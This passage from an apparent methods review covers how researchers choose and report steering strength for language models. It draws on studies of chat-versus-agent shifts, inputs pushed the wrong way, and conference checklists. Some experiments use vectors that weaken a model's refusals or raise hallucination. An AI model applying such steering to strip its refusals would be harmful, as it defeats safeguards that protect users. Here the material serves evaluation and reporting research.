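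Part of ITI's failure on abilities may come from the selection rule. The benchmark picks the strength with the best control score on the calibration data and measures abilities only afterwards. A slightly lower strength might have passed, but the benchmark can't show this because it tests only one strength per method. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the full tradeoff.

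Their rule gives some protection against isolated peaks, because when nearby strengths have almost the same score, they prefer one in a stable region. Suppose the gains at seven evenly spaced strengths are 10, 14, 15, 14, 6, 17 and 5. The 17 is probably a fluke or a very fragile optimum, but a rule that uses stability only to break near-ties would still pick it if a two-point lead counts as clear. Averaging each gain with its two neighbours would favour the 15, with an average of 14.3, over the 17, with an average of 9.3.

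### From chat to agents

Agents work through a task over several turns, calling tools and reading the results. Herbster and colleagues observe that nearly all steering evaluations use single-turn prompts, so developers who steer agents usually rely on a strength chosen in ordinary chat. Theory predicts that the best strength shifts with the context, and SteerScope found that changing the prompt's language can weaken steering. Pinto directly measured the shift between chat and agents.

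The vectors made models refuse more requests or fewer. Pinto ran a full sweep on about 200 requests in chat, then put the same requests into a common agent format with dummy tools and ran the sweep again. For each sweep, Pinto fitted an S-curve to the coherent answers and found its midpoint, the strength at which the vector reaches half of its full effect. The last column divides the two midpoints, so it doesn't depend on each model's units:

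shift = midpoint as an agent / midpoint in chat

| Model | Vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | More refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

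The 95 percent interval excludes a shift of 1 in every row except Qwen 2.5 3B. In the last row, the agent needs only about a third of the strength needed in chat. A developer who tested that vector in chat at a strength of 6 might conclude that it barely weakens refusals, although the same strength would already produce half of its full effect on an agent.

An earlier version of Pinto's paper compared chat and agents at one strength per model and described each model as either amplifying or weakening the effect. The full sweeps don't support that description, because in all five cases Pinto checked, the agent showed a larger effect than chat at some strengths and a smaller one at others. For Llama, the agent's effect was 7 percent of the chat effect at one end of the range and 111 percent at the other.

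Expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's length would not solve the problem. The activations were 9 to 14 percent shorter in the agent format in all five cases. That would make a fixed push slightly stronger, but Llama needed a higher strength in the agent format, and the midpoints for Qwen 2.5 7B fell by more than a third.

Pinto excluded two other cases, one of which shows how broken output can produce a false shift. For the vector that makes OLMo refuse more, the agent's effect was almost complete at a strength of 30, then dropped to zero at 43, where only 1 percent of answers were coherent. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint at 37, more than twice the midpoint in chat, but the measured effect reached its halfway point at a lower strength than in chat.

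The evidence that some models need more strength as agents comes only from Llama, and under a stricter rule about which strengths to include, Llama's interval is consistent with no shift. The chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, which could account for some of the differences. Still, the large shifts in the other models are hard to dismiss. There is also no reliable way to predict them. Before running the sweep on Gemma, Pinto registered a prediction that the agent would need a higher strength, but it needed 38 percent less. For now, developers have to repeat the sweep in the setting where they will use the vector.

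### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average gain can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what researchers want. A simple measure is

wrong-way share = inputs whose score falls / all inputs

Suppose steering raises the score by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other four. The average gain is 1, but the wrong-way share, the fraction of prompts where steering lowers the score, is 40 percent. A paper that reported only the average would show a modest gain and omit the four prompts where the score fell.

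Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one. They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. On this grid, its slope is

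slope = sum of (strength × score) / 7

If the score rises steadily from −3 at the lowest strength to 3 at the highest, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes that input the wrong way. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. Since the slope describes the trend across the whole range, a higher strength would probably push these inputs further in the wrong direction.

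Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. On many datasets, the slope depended on whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

They also tested whether vectors still worked after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was weaker. Vectors generalised better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety work, which often tries to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

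A slope can't show a peak, and Pinto points out that it also can't distinguish a vector with a weaker maximum effect from one that only needs to be applied more strongly. But Tan and colleagues checked other ranges of strength, and according to Pinto the overall trends stayed much the same.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the wrong-way share at a strength of 1 for 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 percent on the easiest dataset to 50 percent on the hardest, and 50 percent is about what an arbitrary direction would produce. Vectors built from seven different kinds of prompt differed a lot in direction but worked about equally well.

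Braun and colleagues also found a warning sign that researchers can check for before running any sweep. Each pair of training examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the differences pointed in scattered directions, the vector had a smaller effect and moved more inputs the wrong way. In a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. If so, no choice of strength will make the vector reliable.

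The wrong-way share can overstate the practical harm because it includes every decrease in score, even one too small to change the model's answer, such as a fall from 4 to 3.5. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how often a wrong-way push would change a model's free-text answers.

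## What a paper should report

Readers need results at more than one strength to work out how wide the usable range is or to check whether a gain depends on retuning. Authors usually have these results already from their sweep. Conference checklists ask for part of this information, and a recent paper proposes a checklist for steering, but a paper can satisfy both without showing where its method fails.

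### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they leave out its checklist. Authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer in a sentence or two. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS asks whether the paper gives the details needed to understand the results, such as "hyperparameters, how they were chosen". In separate guidance, it tells authors to explain how they chose them in the paper or its supplement. Another checklist question covers error bars. In the notes on computing resources, NeurIPS also asks whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

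If the team in the invented sweep had stopped at a strength of 2, it could answer yes to the question about hyperparameters by writing that it chose the strength with the fewest harmful answers. A team that ran the full sweep and reported only the result at 4 could also answer yes. The answer about compute might show that there were other runs, but not how they turned out, and error bars describe only the strengths in the paper. The checklist would identify a paper that didn't explain its choice, although authors may also answer no if they give a good reason.

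Some conferences ask for more. IJCAI and AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* ask for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, and the criterion behind the final choice. The checklist of the ACL, the main association for language-processing research, also asks for the bounds of each hyperparameter and the exact number of runs, according to *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023). An older checklist by the researcher Joelle Pineau, summarised in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), asks for the range as well. With any of these, readers would see that the first team had stopped at 2 and chosen the top of its range, but they still wouldn't see the second team's results at 1, 2 and 8.

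Authors often leave out tuning ranges, especially for the methods they compare against. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found 41 articles that discussed tuning their own model, but only 14 that gave the ranges and 4 that gave the best values. None gave the best values for the baselines, and 94 percent gave no ranges for them. Software fault prediction is a very different field from AI safety, but Lee and colleagues found similar neglect of baselines in research on LoRA.

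### A checklist for steering

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a different failure, in which a vector seems to repair a model's reasoning but only makes it give one answer more often. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether a second statement followed from a first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The unsteered model missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. When they steered it only on the types of question where "contradiction" was correct, accuracy on those questions reached 100 percent. When they then steered it on 500 questions of types it already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

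Their checklist asks researchers to do five things:

- Test the vector on related tasks that the model already gets at least 95 percent right.
- Report side effects both with steering always on and with steering only on the target task.
- Plot how often the model gives each answer before and after steering.
- Compare the vector with simply adding a constant to the score of the wanted answer.
- Measure how closely the vector lines up with the directions that raise the answer tokens' scores.

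These checks would probably detect the preference for a letter that Gao and colleagues found, as well as some damage to behaviour close to the target. None of them requires results at more than one strength.

With steering always on, Yuan and Vlachos's sweep lists an accuracy of 100 percent at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68 percent at 1.5 and 2, slightly below the unsteered 70 percent. They chose 1.5, which is past the drop. They write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the other questions. That would conflict with the listed results if the 100 percent covered all questions, but their appendix describes it as accuracy on contradictions only. If so, the sweep doesn't show what happened to the other questions at the lower strengths. Adding a column for those questions would show whether the collapse comes from the vector or the chosen strength.

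Other tests do support their diagnosis. Steering only the final answer token restored full accuracy on contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it restored none.

### Ten things to report

The next table lists what a paper needs to report about the strength of its intervention. "Established" means researchers or conferences have already proposed the item, and "inference" means the item follows from failures in published sweeps.

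| | What to report | Failure it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit of strength, with the lengths of the vector and the activations | A number that readers can't compare or reuse | Inference |
| 2 | The range, and the reason for it | A sweep that stops before the effect or the damage appears | Established |
| 3 | Every value tried | Gaps in the grid, or unwelcome results left out | Partly established |
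| 4 | Results at zero and at the failing end | A gain with no starting point, or an upper limit that nobody found | Partly established |
| 5 | Harm, coherence and ability at each value | Broken output that counts as safe | Inference |
| 6 | The selection rule and its data | A hidden filter, or a gain inflated by luck | Established |
| 7 | Whether the choice lies at an edge | A best value outside the range | Established |
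| 8 | The number of trials for each method, including baselines | A win over a badly tuned baseline | Established |
| 9 | Results at half and double the chosen strength | A gain that exists only near one value | Inference |
| 10 | The result with one fixed setting across tasks | A gain that depends on retuning | Partly established |

The conference checklists cover the range and the selection rule. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), also recommends that researchers defend their choice of range. It recommends including values at which performance starts to degrade, which covers the failing end in item 4. Patterson and colleagues recommend the edge check. Dodge and colleagues argue that a claim about which method performs best is reproducible only if it accounts for the search budget.

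Three of these items are only partly established. IJCAI and AAAI ask authors to report how many values they tried, but not to list them or give the result at each one. The advice to test the failing end doesn't require authors to report the results. Adkins and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using one setting across tasks, but they studied reinforcement learning algorithms, so applying the idea to safety methods is an inference.

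The factor of two in item 9 is a rule of thumb, with some support from Pinto's comparison of chat and agents. For five of the six vectors, a strength chosen in chat acted on the agent like 0.8 to 1.6 times that strength, so results at half and double the chosen strength would have covered the change. They would not have covered it for the sixth, where the chosen strength acted like 2.8 times as much.

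Some methods need a different version of item 9. In contrastive decoding, authors should halve and double the effective weight. If they chose an α of 0.5, the effective weight is 2, so they should test an α of 0 (a weight of 1) and an α of 0.75 (a weight of 4). For full ablation, the equivalent test uses removal weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Papers on defences against later fine-tuning should report the whole list twice, once for each of their two sweeps.

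### The list filled in

In this version of the invented sweep, the team steers a model with a vector of length 5. The details added to the original sweep are also invented.

| | Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit | Multiples of the vector. The activations have an average length of 100, so each unit is a 5 percent push |
| 2 | Range | 1 to 8. The team doubled the strength until almost no answers were readable |
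| 3 | Values | 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with no other runs |
| 4 | Zero and failing end | At 0: 40% harmful, 98% readable. At 8: 0% harmful, 4% readable |
| 5 | Measures at each value | All five rows, with harmful answers, readability and exam accuracy |
| 6 | Selection rule and data | Fewest harmful answers with at least 90% readable and 60% accuracy, on 200 validation prompts. This gives a strength of 2 |
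| 7 | Edge | No, because 2 lies inside the range |
| 8 | Trials | Four strengths for steering, and four wordings for the baseline, a prompt that asks for safe answers |
| 9 | Half and double | At 1: 30% harmful, 97% readable, 65% accuracy. At 4: 5% harmful, 61% readable, 51% accuracy |
| 10 | Fixed setting | Not tested. The team used one model and one kind of harmful prompt |

The team then tests the chosen strength on 300 new prompts. It could summarise the work in one sentence: "A push of 10 percent cut harmful answers from 41 to 16 percent on new prompts, but a push of 20 percent left only 61 percent of answers readable." Including the readability result gives users a reason not to raise the strength in the hope of more safety.

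Item 9 needed no extra runs here because each strength in the grid is double the one before. The table also makes the gaps easy to see. The team can't claim that a strength of 2 works on other models or tasks. It didn't measure over-refusal, so the drop in harmful answers might come with refusals of harmless requests.

### What a sweep costs

Reporting items 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 needs no new runs, because they describe work that the authors have already done. The other four may need new runs, but there are ways to fit these into the compute budget.

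Much of the compute in a steering search goes on trying every strength at every layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* starts from a full search of 22 layers and five strengths between 1 and 10, which comes to 110 runs for each behaviour and model. To shrink it, the paper takes the training examples with and without the behaviour, finds each example's position along the steering direction, and scores the layer by how well the two groups separate:

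d′ = |mean with − mean without| / √(½ × (variance with + variance without))

If the groups average 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If each standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Calculating d′ requires no more model runs because it uses the activations already collected to compute the vector. The paper then tests the five strengths only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs, or at the top three layers, which takes 15.

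The table shows how much of the full search's gain the shorter searches recovered. Each figure is the median across combinations of five behaviours and three models.

| Test | Activations used to build the vector | 5 runs (%) | 15 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The answer letter | 83 | 97 |
| Free text | Average over the response | 89 | 100 |
| Free text | Last token before the response | 80 | 99 |
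| Free text | Last token of the response | 33 | 90 |

In some cases, the 15-run shortcut fell much further short of the full search than the medians indicate. When the researchers tried to increase hallucination in free text, using vectors built from the last token before the response, Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 0.60 with 15 runs, but to 0.97 with the full search. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers showing hallucination rose from 36 to 66 percent with 15 runs and to 80 percent with all 110. A paper that used the shortcut and found a weak effect would therefore need to try more layers before concluding that steering doesn't work.

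The shortcut reduces the number of layers but keeps every strength, so it fits the reporting list well. Keeping three layers would have cut the *Typhoon* search from 224 runs to 24, and some of the saved runs could have been used to test a wider range of strengths. But the shortcut can't correct for a range that is too narrow. If the best strength is above 10, the vector can do better than the search shows, even if the search recovers 100 percent of the measured gain.

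Researchers can also use fewer prompts. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered at most 100 individual entries of a model's activations, and tuned both the number of entries and the strength. On Llama 2 7B, their full search raised average accuracy on five tasks from 56.0 to 61.3 percent. A search with only 100 validation samples raised it to 61.0 percent, 94 percent of the full search's gain. This smaller search took about five minutes for one task on a single H100 processor.

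The small search's success is a little surprising, since accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. It probably worked because many settings were almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one lowered accuracy only slightly. On COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, performance varied by only about 1.5 percent for strengths from 20 to 50, as long as the method steered at least 64 entries. A method that works well only in a narrow range of settings would need more prompts. The comparison may understate how well the small search did, because the paper's table of datasets lists test questions but no validation set. If the full search used the test questions, its result is slightly inflated.

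A small sample is much less suitable for the final safety result. If none of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3 percent. Most of the prompts should therefore go to the chosen setting and the settings closest to it.

### Any range is still a choice

A reported range can still be arbitrary, because someone has to decide where it starts and ends. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, answer this objection for multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. Researchers list the reasonable alternatives for each decision in a study, then repeat the study with each combination to see whether the conclusion holds. When there are too many combinations to run, Bell and colleagues test some and use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

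They accept that researchers still have to choose the set of alternatives, but argue that picking bounds is more principled than picking single points. Stating the bounds also lets others see and criticise the researchers' assumptions, and extend the search.

In one example, Bell and colleagues compared the training algorithms SGD and Adam at different learning rates and values of ε, a constant in Adam's formula. SGD did better over a wide band of learning rates and Adam did better at the lowest ones, while ε made almost no difference. Cooper and colleagues had found that tuning ε removed SGD's advantage. Bell and colleagues searched ε only up to 0.0001, which may explain the disagreement, and they say a more extensive search might find some modest benefit. Because they reported their range, readers can see that larger values of ε should be tested next.

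Another of their examples gives a reason to map the whole range instead of stopping at the first good setting. They tuned two settings of a simple classifier for breast cancer samples. A search for the best accuracy seemed to find a single good region, but a search that spread out its trials found a long plateau where many combinations did about equally well. When they randomly assigned the samples to two invented groups, the difference in outcomes between the groups varied along the plateau. In safety work, a plateau would let researchers keep the reduction in harm and choose the strength with the fewest side effects.

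The whole project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775, though its models were much smaller than current language models. Bell and colleagues point out that researchers already spend some of this compute on trial and error. They also argue that any resources spent on results that aren't robust are wasted by definition. That goes too far, because a result that holds at only one setting can still be useful to someone who uses that setting.

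### When a narrow sweep is enough

A deployed system usually runs at one fixed strength, so its developer may see little reason to study others. Bell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend moving from exploring to optimising as a project gets closer to deployment. A narrow sweep is enough when all of these conditions hold:

- An earlier wide sweep found the failing end with the same model, vector, layer and prompt format.
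- The narrow sweep includes half and double the chosen strength.
- The developer claims only that this system works at this setting, not that the method beats others.
- Nobody outside the company can change the setting or train the model further.

The second condition matters because a number that stays fixed in use can still have a different effect on new kinds of prompts. If the developer replaces the model or turns a chatbot into an agent, the first condition no longer holds and the developer has to repeat the wide sweep.

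A paper that introduces a method rarely meets these conditions. Its readers will use other models and tasks, and many want to know whether the method is better than the alternatives. They need the wide sweep, even if the authors recommend a single value.

### Reading a paper that reports less

Most papers will leave out some of the ten items. An omission doesn't show that a method fails, but it limits what the result can support. These checks usually take a few minutes:

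1. Find the score without the intervention. If it is missing, the size of the gain is unknown.
2. Find the largest strength tried, and check whether anything broke there. If nothing did, the upper limit is unknown.
3. Check whether the chosen value is the first or last in the list. If the output is still good there, a better value may lie outside the range.
4. If the paper gives only a harm rate, look for sample answers and a coherence or ability score at the same strength. Without them, the low rate could come from broken text.
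5. Compare how many settings the authors tried for their own method and for the baselines. A lead of a few points over a baseline at default settings is weak evidence.
6. When a paper calls a method robust to its settings, check which settings varied and what the authors measured.
7. Look for missing values in the appendix and in the settings files of the released code. In a NeurIPS paper, the checklist at the end may also mention runs that the paper doesn't report.

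Feng and colleagues' appendix gives the usual search range for strength, 1 to 100, and the value chosen for each of three models on seven tasks. Readers can see that three of the 21 values are 100, the top of the range, so stronger steering might have worked better in those cases. They can also see that the best strength varies at least fivefold across tasks for every model, so the headline results depend on retuning the strength for each task. The paper gives no average for a single fixed strength.

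The authors call the method robust within each task, and their plots for three tasks support this. But all three chosen values of 100 are for WinoGrande and SVAMP, which the plots leave out. The evidence of robustness therefore doesn't cover the tasks where the range is most likely to have been too short.
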